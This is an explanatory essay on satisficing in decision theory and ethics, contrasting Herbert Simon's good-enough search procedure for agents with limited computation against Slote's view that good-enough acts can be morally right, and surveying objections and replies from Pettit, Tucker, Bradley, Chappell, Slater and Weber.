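# Satisficing consequentialism as a response to bounded computation

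## What is satisficing, and what is it for?

Satisficing means choosing the first option that is good enough. The American social scientist Herbert Simon described it in 1955 and named it a year later, combining "satisfy" and "suffice". He had in mind people and organisations that cannot find the best option because they know too little or the calculation is too large for them. Since 1984, moral philosophers have also debated whether a good-enough act can be right, mostly as part of an older debate about consequentialism.

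Act consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that under classic utilitarianism, the best-known theory of this type, breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on other people, not because the agent promised. The definition of act consequentialism doesn't specify how good the consequences must be. Consequentialists have traditionally required the best consequences available. Maximizing means requiring or choosing the option that is best by the relevant measure.

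Agents are seldom sure what an act will lead to, so many consequentialists rank acts by expected value, the average of an act's possible values weighted by their probabilities. If an act *a* can lead to several outcomes *s*, each with a value V(*s*) and a probability P(*s* given *a*), then

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × V(*s*)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Suppose a relief agency can send its truck over a mountain road, with an 80 percent chance of reaching 100 people and a 20 percent chance of reaching nobody, or along the coast, where it will certainly reach 70. The mountain road has an expected value of 80 people reached and the coast road 70, so an agency that maximizes expected value takes the mountain road. If snow then blocks the pass, the coast road would have been better after all. Brad Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, accordingly separates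 expected-value consequentialism, on which the agency still acted rightly, from actual-consequence consequentialism, on which it did not.

Hooker also relies on a distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. The criterion is what makes an act right, whether or not the agent can apply it, and the procedure is the method the agent uses to choose. In the simplest version of act consequentialism, as *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes it, one calculation serves as both. The agent works out the expected value of every available act and performs the one with the highest. But the two can differ, and Hooker argues that consequentialists should prescribe a procedure made up mostly of rules, even though act consequentialists give rules no part in the criterion. The relief agency might tell its dispatchers always to use the coast road in winter, because dispatchers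 misjudge the snow, and an act consequentialist could endorse the instruction while judging each trip by its results.

Simon's satisficing is a decision procedure. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote used the same word for a view about what makes an act right, and the two ideas are easy to confuse.

### Simon's procedure

The philosopher Philip Pettit breaks the maximizer's method into three steps: list all the options, evaluate each, and choose the best. Traditional economics assumed an agent who could do this. Simon's 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, lists what this would require. The agent must foresee every outcome and be able to judge whether one of any two outcomes is better or both are equally good. To maximize expected value, she also needs a probability for each outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations in choices of any complexity,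 or that they could.

Simon first simplified the evaluation of options by replacing a full scale of values with two, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. His example is a man selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price and anything less as unsatisfactory. That price is the seller's aspiration level, the value an option must reach to count as good enough. Simon took the term "aspiration level" from psychology, where Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace it to German work by Dembo in 1931 and to Kurt Lewin's English writings of 1935.

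An obvious objection is that offers of 16,000 and 25,000 dollars both count as satisfactory, though any sensible seller would prefer the second. Simon replied that a seller often does not have both offers at once. Offers come one after another, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the choice is between 16,000 dollars now and whatever may turn up later. Simon added that two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, can be a fair approximation to a finer scale when gains above the aspiration level matter little to the agent.

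The second simplification concerns the search. The satisficer does not list everything before evaluating anything. She proceeds like this:

1. Set an aspiration level, or several if there are several things she cares about.
2. Examine one option.
3. If it meets every level, take it and stop.
4. If it does not, examine the next, and revise the level if the search goes badly.

An option with scores V₁, V₂ and so on passes when each Vᵢ is at least kᵢ, the level for that criterion. The chooser never has to add the scores together. Simon thought this useful for someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige, who may have no common unit for measuring all three.

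In the fourth step, the agent's aspiration level rises over later choices if she finds satisfactory options easily and falls if she finds them only with difficulty. Simon called this principle vague, but it fixes two problems with the procedure. If no option is satisfactory, the level falls until one is, so the search eventually ends. If too many are satisfactory, a rising level rules out more of them until few remain. An agent can also respond to failure by widening the search, since she usually considers only a small part of the existing options at first. Simon described agents who rely more on widening the search than on lowering the level as more persistent.

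Simon's 1955 paper does not use the word "satisfice", which comes from a companion paper of 1956. There he concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize. The broader term "bounded rationality", for rational choice by agents with limited knowledge and computing capacity, first appeared in his 1957 book *Models of Man*, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the 1955 paper. Economists were slow to take up these ideas. Artinger and colleagues found only 35 citations of the 1955 paper up to 1969. Interest grew in the 1970s, and Simon won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 1978.

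### A hotel room, chosen twice

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, illustrates the procedure with a traveller booking a room for a conference. She wants a hotel with at least three stars and a continental breakfast, within five miles of the venue, for less than 150 dollars. Thorstad gives no full list of hotels, so the list below is invented. It shows the hotels in the order the traveller finds them.

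| Room | Price | Distance | Stars | Breakfast | Rewards program | Meets all four levels? | Maximizer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 6 miles | 4 | yes | yes | no (too far) | 135 |
| B | $90 | 2 miles | 4 | no | no | no (no breakfast) | 140 |
| C | $149 | 4 miles | 3 | yes | no | yes | 26 |
| D | $95 | 1 mile | 4 | yes | no | yes | 155 |

The satisficer rejects A and B, reaches C, books it and stops. She never looks at D.

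A maximizer begins by finding all four rooms. To evaluate them she needs rates of exchange between unlike goods, which the satisficer never had to think about. Say that each star is worth 60 dollars to her, breakfast 15 and the rewards program 10, and that she would pay 5 dollars to avoid each mile of travel. A room's score is then the worth of its features less the cost of travel and the price. Room A comes to 240 + 15 + 10 − 30 − 100 = 135. She works out the other three in the same way and books D. (If she suspected that the listings were unreliable, she would need probabilities too, and the scores would become expected values.)

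On these figures, the satisficer has booked the worst of the four rooms. This is partly bad luck, since she would have taken D if it had come up first. The rest follows from three features of satisficing that Thorstad picks out. First, she is indifferent to price differences below her limit, so a room at 149 dollars passes just as one at 95 does. Second, she gives no weight to goods that aren't on her list, such as the rewards program at A. Third, she makes no trade-offs between criteria. She rejects room B because it doesn't include breakfast, although it costs 59 dollars less than C and the difference would easily cover breakfast elsewhere.

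This has to be weighed against the work she saved, which is trivial with four rooms. But a large city may have thousands, and the maximizer has to score every one. The satisficer's effort depends on how common acceptable rooms are. If one room in twenty meets her levels and she checks them in random order, she will look at about twenty on average, whether the city has four hundred rooms or forty thousand. She also needs no rates of exchange between criteria, only a yes or no on each. Thorstad accepts that satisficing is a rational way to decide in many settings. Evaluating the act of booking room C is harder.

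### Missing facts and missing computation

The traveller did not know which rooms existed, and comparing them all would have taken time. Simon's examples of the house seller and the chess player illustrate these two problems separately.

The house seller's calculation is trivial, because he only has to compare an offer with a number. But he lacks information about what the next buyer will bid, and he cannot calculate that from today's offer.

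A chess player sees the whole board and knows what each move does. Every position, as Simon points out, is objectively won, lost or drawn. The best move therefore follows from facts she already has, but she cannot work it out. Simon estimated that looking sixteen moves ahead in the middle of a game, eight by each side, means considering about 10²⁴ legal variations. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need some 32 million years. For complete games, Artinger and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10¹²⁰, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Simon and Schaeffer (1992) write in *The game of chess*, "Difficulty in chess is computational difficulty", and they meant for machines as well as people. A player can follow a few lines deeply or many lines a short way, but neither method comes close to covering the whole game.

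Simon thought that strong players satisfice here too. The player picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position and then checks Black's replies. If one of them lets Black escape, she drops the move and tries another. She is looking for a good move, which may not be the best. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. Two positions and a rough count are thin evidence for the exact figure, but the saving is about 22 orders of magnitude, so it would still be very large if the count were badly off. The saving depends on the game. If few of the won positions were recognisable as won, the player would have little to aim at. Sometimes satisficing does as well as finding the best move, since a player who has found a forced checkmate gains nothing by looking for another.

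With enough computing power, the chess player would play perfectly, but the seller would still be guessing about tomorrow's buyer. Artinger and colleagues make the same distinction in more detail. Under what they call risk, the agent knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and under ambiguity she knows the outcomes but not the probabilities. Under uncertainty, in their strict sense, nobody can list the outcomes in advance, as when planning a picnic, an example they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. An intractable problem, by contrast, can be well defined but have so many options or outcomes that no mind or machine can identify the best option. After surveying more than sixty years of research, they conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing under risk but can outperform more complex methods under uncertainty or intractability.

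Simon believed that real agents are ordinarily short of both information and computing capacity. He set out to describe a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, in the environments they live in. He treated limited computing capacity as being as much a part of the agent's situation as limited information. An animal cannot choose by a calculation it is unable to carry out, just as it cannot choose to run faster than its top speed. He admitted that his evidence was mostly introspection and common observation.

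Everyday cases support him fairly well, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* considers a person looking for an apartment. She is missing information, since she does not have a full list of what is on the market and would struggle to say how likely apartment B is to remain available if the owner of A turns her down. The same article reports the philosopher John Pollock's argument about planning a week. If a week contains 300 decisions with only two options each, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible plans, or about 10⁹⁰. Even someone who knew exactly how each plan would turn out could not go through them all.

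A consequentialist who accepts all this still has to say why an agent would settle for good enough. The agent may settle because the best option takes too many resources to find or is impossible to identify, or because, as Slote holds, a good-enough act can be right even when she knows of a better one. The consequentialist also has to say what sets the standard. The traveller simply picked 150 dollars, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worry that working out a sensible threshold may be as hard as optimizing. Finally, she has to say whether the satisficer is pursuing the highest expected value by a less demanding method, counting the resources spent on search, or is applying a different kind of standard.

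## How does satisficing to save computation differ from satisficing as a moral principle?

Simon's chess player settles for a good move because she cannot find the best one. If a friend showed her a better move, and she could see that it was better, she would play it. Simon assumed the same about firms. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote (1985) cites Simon's remark, in a 1959 survey, that a firm with several options at or above its aspiration level will choose the best of those it knows about. Slote thought a person could reasonably settle for a good enough option even when she knew of a better one and could have it without any extra sacrifice. He also thought consequentialists could build a theory of right action on that idea.

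Computational satisficing means settling for a good-enough option because finding or verifying the best one takes too much computation or is infeasible. Basic satisficing is the moral view that a good-enough act is right even if the agent knows of a better one that would demand no more of them.

### Slote's proposal

Slote set out the moral view in 1984, in a symposium called *Satisficing Consequentialism*. He observed that consequentialists usually make two claims together:

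1. Whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are.
2. Only the best consequences available are good enough to make an act right.

Slote proposed keeping the claim that an act's rightness depends on how good its consequences are, while dropping the claim that an act must have the best consequences to be right. The first claim does not entail the second. Let V(*a*) be the goodness of act *a*'s consequences. A maximizer holds that *a* is right if V(*a*) ≥ V(*b*) for every other act *b* the agent could perform. A satisficing consequentialist holds that *a* is right if V(*a*) ≥ *k*, where *k* may be lower than the value of the best act.

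Setting *k* below the best leaves room for supererogation, which is doing more than duty requires. Byron's *Introduction* to the 2004 essay collection *Satisficing and Maximizing* gives the example of an emergency in which a bystander probably has to phone for help but doesn't have to risk her life. If she does risk it, most people think she has gone beyond her duty. A maximizer has trouble agreeing, because if the best act is always required, no act can go beyond duty.

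One of Slote's examples is a resort hotel manager who finds a family of four in a broken-down car outside. They cannot afford a cabin, and she lets them have one for free. She goes down the list of empty cabins and picks the first one that is in good repair and big enough for four, without checking whether a nicer one comes later. Slote expected most people to think she had acted well. A maximizing consequentialist has to hold that she should have given the family a nicer cabin if one was empty and giving it away would have made nobody worse off.

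So far the manager is following Simon's procedure, and a maximizer can easily approve of her, since it was late and reading the whole list may have been more trouble than it was worth. Slote rules this out by stipulating that she is not trying to save search time and stops because the cabin is good enough for the family. Without the stipulation, the story is an ordinary case of bounded search, so it supports basic satisficing only for readers who keep the stipulation in mind. That is hard to do, because people who approve of the manager probably picture a real hotel at night, where reading on takes effort, and it is difficult to know how much of their approval would remain if it took none.

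Slote's example of the dying warrior avoids this problem because it involves no search. The warrior may make one wish, and he asks that his family be comfortably well off, knowing he could have asked that they be as well off as possible. Slote thought nobody would accuse the warrior of failing his family.

The third example concerns only the agent's own good. An office worker has had a decent lunch and by mid-afternoon is neither hungry nor full. He knows he would enjoy a free candy bar or Coca-Cola from the company refrigerator next to his desk, and he isn't dieting, busy, or worried about spoiling his dinner. He takes nothing because he is fine as he is. Slote notes that this goes further than the economists had gone. Their satisficer doesn't try for more, while this man turns down a pleasure he could certainly have. Slote concedes that the snack is so small a good that the man may not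 regard himself as missing anything. Slote therefore prefers fairy tales in which the hero asks for a pot of gold, or enough to live on comfortably, when he could have asked for far more.

### Is the better option really better?

A maximizer can reply that the hero may be afraid of offending whoever grants the wish, or of being corrupted by too much wealth, in which case the modest wish is the best one for him. Pettit made this point. Slote accepts that it fits some people but denies that it must fit everyone who asks for less than they could get.

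Byron describes a more general version of the same move, in which we identify what makes an option good enough and add that feature to our account of what the agent values. For example, someone who buys a good-enough car also cares about the time and money a longer search would take. Once her preferences include these, the car she bought counts as the best choice.

Slote answers with a comparison to self-sacrifice. A person who dies to save others did what he most wanted to do, but philosophers no longer conclude that he must have been pursuing his own good. In the same way, the man who doesn't want the snack may still be giving up something good for him. This is a fair reply to the claim that people always choose what benefits them most, but it is less effective against the claim that rational people choose what they most prefer, everything considered. Byron imagines having a bottle of Zinfandel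 and a bottle of Shiraz, and preferring the Zinfandel at that moment. If that preference already sums up all his reasons, it is hard to see how it could be rational to open the Shiraz just because it is satisfactory. Byron suggests that a defender of Slote could think of rationality as a set of duties, which might require only a certain level. But he adds that the idea of going beyond one's duty fits better in deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and constraints, than in consequentialism.

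### Pettit's two theses

Philip Pettit replied to Slote in the same symposium. He held that a consequentialist can have good reason to satisfice, but that satisficing without such a reason is irrational. He therefore disagreed with Slote only about people who have nothing to gain by satisficing.

He discussed two good reasons to satisfice, one associated with Simon and the other with Solon, the Athenian lawgiver traditionally credited with the advice "nothing in excess".

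Simon's reason for satisficing is to save computation. A satisficer cuts short two of the maximizer's three steps, listing the options and evaluating them. Pettit worried that working out how far to cut them short might start a regress of its own. Once an agent has finished both steps, she has no work left to avoid. Suppose the hotel manager has looked at cabin 4, which is good enough, and cabin 9, which she can see is better. Giving the family cabin 4 saves her no computation, so limited computation cannot explain why she would do it.

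Solon's reason for satisficing is a habit of moderation. Someone who always tries for the most may end up anxious and often disappointed, so a person in the habit of being content with enough may do better over a lifetime. Slote finds this psychologically plausible too. Unlike the need to save computation, this habit can lead someone to pass over a better option she has already examined. For example, a moderate person will decline a second dessert that she knows she would enjoy.

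Saving computation is still a maximizer's reason to satisfice, because the habit is justified by its results. Metapsychology's *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a review of Byron's collection, describes Kate, who refuses chocolates after a good meal because she has had enough. If she is watching her weight, or is unwilling to take more time off work, she is settling for less enjoyment at one moment to do better overall. Slote, by contrast, wanted to defend moderation that is not for the sake of anything else.

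Pettit argues that someone who chooses moderate wealth over great wealth has a reason to choose moderate wealth, because it is good enough. But she has no reason to choose it *in preference to* great wealth, which is also good enough and better. The first of Slote's two answers is that people often choose rationally without a reason to prefer one option to another. The British politician Arthur Balfour reportedly spent twenty minutes at the foot of a double staircase, looking for a reason to go up one side and not the other. The example doesn't help much, because the two staircases were equally good and the dispute is about unequal options.

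Slote's better answer is that "this is far more than I need" is itself a reason, even though it does not move a committed maximizer. To show that it can move ordinary people, he imagines a stack of free morning newspapers. Many people would take only one copy, even if two were no harder to carry or throw away and nobody else would go short. They are equally well off either way, so concern for their own well-being cannot explain their choice. Pettit could reply that lack of need only breaks ties and never outweighs a real benefit. Slote finds this position unstable. He compares it with that of the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who let equality decide between acts only when they produced equal happiness. Slote argues that if equality matters at all, it should matter more than that, and he thinks the same is true of lack of need. This is plausible, but the newspaper example doesn't prove it, since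 some considerations may be weak enough to matter only in a tie.

### Tucker's distinction

Slote and Pettit each described agents who knowingly settle for less than the best, but they had no agreed way to classify them. Tucker offers a classification in *How to Think About Satisficing*. He starts with submaximization, which means choosing an option when a better one was available. People often submaximize out of ignorance, and Tucker reports a consensus that someone who doesn't know all her options may take the best one she knows of, provided it is good enough. To rule out ignorance as an excuse, he considers only "transparent" situations, in which the agent knows exactly what her options are and how they rank.

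The chess player's situation is not transparent, because she knows every legal move but cannot rank them. The traveller looking for a hotel room has neither a full list nor a ranking. Computational satisficing therefore falls outside Tucker's subject, and anyone who settles for less than the best in a transparent situation needs a justification other than saving computation.

Tucker finds that most people who defend settling for less than the best appeal to what he calls a countervailing consideration, something independent of the good at stake that counts against getting more of it. An agent may accept less total well-being because the option with the most would violate someone's rights or be worse for her family. She may be pursuing two goods that have no common scale. Or there may be no best option, as when a genie offers any level of well-being she names. In each case the agent still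 aims for as much of the good as she can get, but something else stops her. Tucker calls this motivated submaximization.

Tucker reserves the word "satisficing" for a stricter case, in which the agent aims at a certain amount of a good, less than the most she could have, and chooses a worse option because it meets that aim. She must also have the aim purely for its own sake. Tucker adds this condition because, as Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan pointed out in 1986, someone could train herself to care about having enough for its own sake after learning that people who do so end up with the most. Her final aim would still be to have the most. The same condition excludes Solon's reason and Kate's chocolates.

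Tucker concludes that nearly all the existing defences of satisficing support only motivated submaximization, or at best show that one of the two must be acceptable. He allows two possible exceptions, by Peter Vallentyne and Jason Rogers. Motivated submaximization, he notes, is acceptable only if something besides the amount of good in the options can bear on the choice, and Slote's first claim in 1984 was that nothing else does. An act consequentialist therefore cannot appeal to rights that stand apart from good consequences, or to a special tie with her family that the ranking of outcomes leaves out. The genie's offer seems to be an exception, but there even a maximizer has to settle somewhere. If the consequentialist wants good-enough acts to be right in ordinary cases, where a known best act is available, she needs the stricter kind of satisficing, for which Tucker found no positive argument.

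### Can anyone defend settling for its own sake?

Tucker thinks the stricter kind survives its three best-known objections. The most popular objection is that there is always some reason to choose a better option over a worse one, and that when there is a reason to choose one option, choosing another is appropriate only if a countervailing consideration supports it. The satisficer has no such consideration, so on this view her choice is never appropriate.

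Tucker accepts the first premise and rejects the second, by separating two things a reason can do. It can *require*, so that ignoring it is inappropriate unless something outweighs it. The pain of an operation is a reason of this type against having the operation. Or it can *justify*, so that acting on it is appropriate unless something outweighs it. The pleasure of a snack justifies eating the snack, but it may not require anyone to eat it. If some reasons only justify, an agent can pass them over with nothing on the other side. Tucker then proposes a principle he calls Asymmetry for a better option O1 and a worse option O2:

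- If O2 is not good enough, the fact that O1 is better both justifies and requires choosing O1.
- If O2 is good enough, the fact that O1 is better justifies choosing O1 but does not require it.

Tucker complains that opponents of satisficing have hardly argued that merely justifying reasons are impossible. Shelly Kagan, a prominent defender of maximizing, found them hard to imagine. Tucker has a point about the burden of proof. If satisficers accept Asymmetry, denying without argument that such reasons exist assumes that satisficers are wrong. But Tucker gives no independent reason to accept Asymmetry either. The principle also doesn't settle where the threshold lies. For one's own life, Tucker provisionally puts it at being well off, or flourishing.

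Ben Bradley raises the second objection with a counterexample in which an agent goes out of her way to make things worse while staying above the standard. When an act is merely good enough, Bradley argues, there is "just no reason not to do what is best". Tucker answers with a choice between 9 million units of well-being and 9 million and one. The 9 million units are an excellent reason to choose the first option, and whatever justifies choosing one option justifies forgoing the other. This isn't a countervailing reason, because the second option contains the same 9 million units. Tucker supports this with the example of a utilitarian who can give 50 units to Joe or 50 to Jack. The prospect of 50 more units justifies helping Joe and so not helping Jack, or the reverse. The example shows that a single reason can justify either of two choices, but Tucker still needs Asymmetry to show that this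 remains true when one option is better.

The remaining objection is that a satisficer defeats her own purposes by taking less of what she wants when she could have more. This would be true if her final aim were to have as much as possible, but if she aims to have at least 9 million units, then 9 million fully achieves her aim. Tucker adds that incoherence is, if anything, more of a worry for the motivated submaximizer, who aims for as much as possible and then chooses less.

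Tucker himself describes the result as a stalemate, with no good argument on either side. Slater reports in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that philosophers have widely rejected satisficing consequentialism for more than twenty years because it permits agents to gratuitously do less good than they could.

### Three tests

An agent who settles may therefore be short of computation, may have a further purpose that settling serves, or may think that enough is enough. Three questions help to tell computational satisficing from basic satisficing:

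- Does the agent reject an option she knows to be better?
- Would she still settle if computation were free?
- Does the standard govern her search, or does it govern whether the act is right?

| Case | Rejects a known better option? | Still settles if computation is free? | What the standard governs | Kind of satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon's chess player | No | No | When to stop looking for a move | Computational |
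| Resort manager | No, she sees only cabins up to the one she picks | Yes, by Slote's stipulation | Whether the act is right | Basic |
| Dying warrior | Yes | Yes | Whether the act is right | Basic |
| Afternoon snack | Yes | Yes | Whether the choice is reasonable | The counterpart of basic satisficing for one's own good |

The chess player is the clearest case. If computation cost her nothing, she would have no further use for an aspiration level.

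The first question isn't enough on its own. The manager never compares her cabin with a better one, so her behaviour that evening looks exactly like Simon's procedure. Only the answer to the second question distinguishes her from a manager who is tired and wants to finish the list.

The second question can mislead as well. Simon's house seller would go on accepting the first satisfactory offer even with unlimited computing power, because he lacks information. But he isn't a basic satisficer, since he would take the higher of two firm offers that arrived together. Slote changes the story so that the seller would fail this check. A buyer has made a firm bid and doesn't expect an answer for several days, and the seller's agent advises the seller to wait in case a better bid comes in. The seller accepts at once because the price is good enough, even though he knows that he would lose nothing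 by waiting and that waiting has the higher expected value.

Pettit's moderate person, like the warrior, answers yes to the first two questions. She declines the second dessert knowing that she would enjoy it, and more computing power wouldn't change her mind. She differs in that her standard is part of a habit of deciding, which she can defend by its good consequences. A maximizing consequentialist can approve of the habit without accepting that it is ever right to choose less than the best. At dinner she would behave just as a basic satisficer would, so the answer to the third question depends on what justifies the standard.

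### What Slote held later

In the 1985 lectures, Slote restated the moral view as a comparative standard, on which an act may be right if its consequences are very good and close enough to the best the agent could have achieved. This standard does not help an agent short of computation if, as Pettit complained about comparative standards, she has to know the best before she can tell how close she is to it. That objection leaves open whether the standard is a good criterion of rightness.

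The lectures were mostly about choices that affect only the chooser, and there Slote became more cautious about refusing a known better option. Alan Donagan and Jonathan Glover had asked whether his moderate seller should turn down a firm 90,000 dollars when he could have a perfectly good 80,000. Slote answered that he certainly need not, because holding out for more when the price is already good looks like "grubbing", but accepting a higher offer that has already been made does not. A real seller also can never be sure he won't need the extra 10,000, unlike a fairy-tale hero, who can be sure he has enough for life. This answer makes the view seem much less paradoxical, but it also leaves fewer realistic cases in which refusing the better option is clearly reasonable.

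Slote also distinguished two reasons for moderation, neither of which is about saving effort. One is that a person doesn't need more. The other is that a person's present state is already satisfactory. He imagines a nervous hotel employee who offers to swap a guest's newspaper for an identical copy. The guest says he is fine with the one he has, and Slote thinks this is his whole reason. He argued that constant optimizing, though not irrational, makes a person seem needy and unspontaneous. He noted that a satisficer has fewer possibilities to compare, but he valued this for the freer and more self-sufficient character he thought it showed, whereas Simon valued the effort it saved.

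In a footnote, Slote calls the moderate person's reasons "non-consequentialist". This is awkward for satisficing consequentialism, which he hoped the individual cases would support. If a person may refuse wealth for herself because she doesn't need it, it does not obviously follow that she may refuse it on behalf of a family she is trying to help. A consequentialist would have to justify that permission by its consequences.

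On Tucker's reading, Slote had moved further from basic satisficing by the time of his 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing*. The book's moderate agent has a standing reason to choose what is best for her, and she does so unless her lack of need for it gives her a countervailing reason. If Tucker is right, Slote was defending motivated submaximization, and may even have accepted the objection that satisficing without a countervailing reason is never appropriate. Tucker had earlier read Slote differently and corrected himself.

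In *Two Views of Satisficing*, Slote (2004) contrasted the instrumental conception, under which settling for less than the best is rational only if maximizing is impossible or settling serves a larger optimum, with the view that settling is sometimes rational in itself. He acknowledged that the second was still decidedly the minority view. He left the argument between them to the other contributors and wrote about a different distinction.

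## Which objections to satisficing consequentialism apply when the motive is limited computation?

Ben Bradley objects that satisficing consequentialism lets people go out of their way to make things worse. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), he argued that none of several versions of the view was acceptable. Later defenders have mostly tried to answer him. But he was criticizing the moral view, and an agent who settles for a worse act only because she cannot compute the best one is in a different position.

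### The couch case

In the simplest version, an act is right if its consequences are worth at least some number *n* or, when no available act reaches *n*, if no available act has better consequences. Suppose *n* is 20 and an agent is sitting on her couch. If she stays there, the outcome will be worth 100, but she could get up and interfere so that it is worth only 20. Getting up meets the standard, so she may do it, although it makes the world worse by 80 and she gains nothing. Bradley calls this the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

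Tying the standard to the best available outcome reduces the loss but does not remove it. The table applies the main versions to the couch example. The figures 0.9 and 10 and the worst option's value of 0 are illustrative.

| Version | Act *a* is right if | She may turn 100 into |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute level | V(*a*) ≥ 20, or *a* is the best act | 20 |
| Fraction of the range | V(*a*) is at least 0.9 of the way from the worst option to the best | 90 |
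| Fixed distance from the best | V(*a*) + 10 ≥ the value of the best act | 90 |
| Mixture | V(*a*) ≥ 20 and V(*a*) + 10 ≥ the value of the best act | 90 |

For any standard below the best, someone can always describe a case in which doing nothing would produce the best outcome and a deliberate act would produce a worse one that still meets the standard. A standard for each person's welfare has the same problem, because it would let an agent reduce someone's life from excellent to satisfactory.

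In *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, Rogers (2010) considers a rule that lets an agent leave a good situation alone but not make it worse than it was, and finds a counterexample. Smith eats a cookie. If he had left it, he would have had the same pleasure anyway, and other people would have had some too. Eating it leaves things no worse than before, so the rule permits it, but it stops an improvement that was already on its way.

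Maximizers also have to defend some ugly acts, such as a surgeon secretly killing one person to supply organs for five, but they can at least claim that the killing has the best results. As Slater (2023) points out in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, a satisficer in these cases has to defend an act even though, by her own standard, a better one was available.

### Replies that count the agent's burden

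*You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily* (Turri 2005) responds to a case Tim Mulgan published in 2001. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. Mary is on a bridge above the line with two sandbags and a bystander named Bob, and none of her options requires any sacrifice from her. If she throws the heavy sandbag, everyone lives. If she throws the light one, two passengers die. If she throws Bob, he and one passenger die. If she shoots Bob, his body stops the trolley and all ten passengers live. A satisficer who accepts throwing the light sandbag as good enough must also accept shooting Bob, because one person dies instead of two.

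Turri denies that throwing the light sandbag is good enough. He proposes that an outcome is good enough only if it is at least as good as any the agent could have achieved without giving up something that matters appreciably to her. Mary could throw the heavy sandbag without such a sacrifice, so the light one fails this condition. By the same condition, the agent on the couch must stay there. But the condition is only necessary, and Turri considers a version in which Mary has a weak spine and throwing the heavy sandbag would paralyse her. If we count only lives, the best she can then do without sacrifice is to shoot Bob, so the condition excludes the light sandbag but not the murder. Turri correctly replies that his view still doesn't imply that the murder is permissible, but he grants that it would be good to have a sufficient condition too.

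Mulgan objected that a view like this isn't consequentialist, because it defines obligations partly by how much acts burden the agent. Rogers replies that the agent's burden is itself part of the outcome. That may show the view is consequentialist, but a consequentialist who counts everyone's burdens alike still has to explain why the agent's own should excuse her. Rogers's version allows less than the best only when the better act would demand a comparatively significant sacrifice, or when the improvement is too slight for the effort it takes. He concedes he has no precise way to judge comparative significance. He also distinguishes gratuitous prevention, which the agent does for no reason, from inappropriate prevention, for which she has some reason but not a good enough one.

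In *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), Richard Yetter Chappell limits the effort that morality can require instead of setting a threshold for how much good an act must do. An act is permissible if no alternative would do more good while requiring no more than X units of willpower, or no more than the act itself takes, whichever is greater. An agent may not get up from the couch to make things worse, because staying there would do more good and take no willpower. Chappell measures burdens in willpower because the same loss can be easier or harder to accept. A man who wakes to find that he has set up a large gift to charity while sleepwalking may find it fairly easy to let the payment go through. Setting up the same gift while awake would be much harder, though it would cost him the same.

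An agent might want to interfere so badly that she needs willpower to stay seated. Chappell handles this case by defining X, the effort ceiling, as the most effort that this agent, at this time, must be willing to make to show adequate moral concern. An independent theory of blame settles what is adequate. Malice is incompatible with adequate concern, so a malicious agent's ceiling rises until it covers the effort of restraining herself. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* (2019), Chappell defends a satisficing account of obligation alongside a maximizing account of what there is most reason to do, so he does not offer the first as a rival to maximizing. By Tucker's classification, Turri, Rogers and Chappell all defend motivated submaximization, because each lets the agent do less than the best only when something counts against doing more.

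Slater objected in 2020 that Chappell's rule is too harsh on people who do more than they must. Suppose a son has no duty to take his mother out, but takes her to his favourite restaurant when going to hers would have taken equal effort and produced slightly more happiness overall. The son has acted wrongly under the rule. Slater later conceded that a defender could accept this as a minor wrong, but found a worse problem. Two children are about to be crushed, and an agent can save one or both by letting her arms be crushed. She plausibly has no duty to save either. But one child has a cold, and the thought of catching it makes saving both very slightly harder. Chappell's rule then permits her to lose her arms, save one child and leave the other.

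A natural repair is to compare each act with others that take roughly the same effort. Slater imagines a donor who finds any gift from £50 to £99 about equally hard but finds £100 noticeably harder. Fifty pounds saves a child, each further pound does a little more good, and £100 saves two children. If the donor compares gifts of similar effort only once, the rule could select £99, which saves one child and provides some toys. If she has to repeat the comparison from each new level, the rule may lead her step by step to the enormous sacrifices that satisficing was supposed to spare her.

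### Weber's ratio

Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, blames these troubles on the ceiling itself. Below the ceiling, Chappell's rule asks too much. A man with a spare bouquet could walk through bad weather to give it to a neighbour, who would enjoy it a little, and Weber thinks nobody should blame him for staying in his chair. Above the ceiling the rule asks too little. A man stuck on a railway track can save himself only by blowing up a crowded train, and Weber thinks he must not do it, however hard it is to accept death. What matters, Weber argues, is how much extra good an agent gets for each extra unit of burden:

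BUR(*a*, *b*) = (goodness of *a* − goodness of *b*) / (burden of *a* − burden of *b*)

An act is permissible if no alternative does more good for the same burden or less, and no better but more burdensome alternative has a high enough ratio of extra good to extra burden. In Slater's own figures for his type of case, doing nothing takes no effort and yields 0, a middling act takes 5 units of effort and yields 10, and a slightly harder act, say 6 units, yields 10,000. The ratio is 9,990 for moving from the middling act to the best one, and about 1,667 for moving from nothing to the best. If the required ratio is 2,000, the agent may do nothing but may not stop at the middling act, which is the verdict Slater wanted for the two children.

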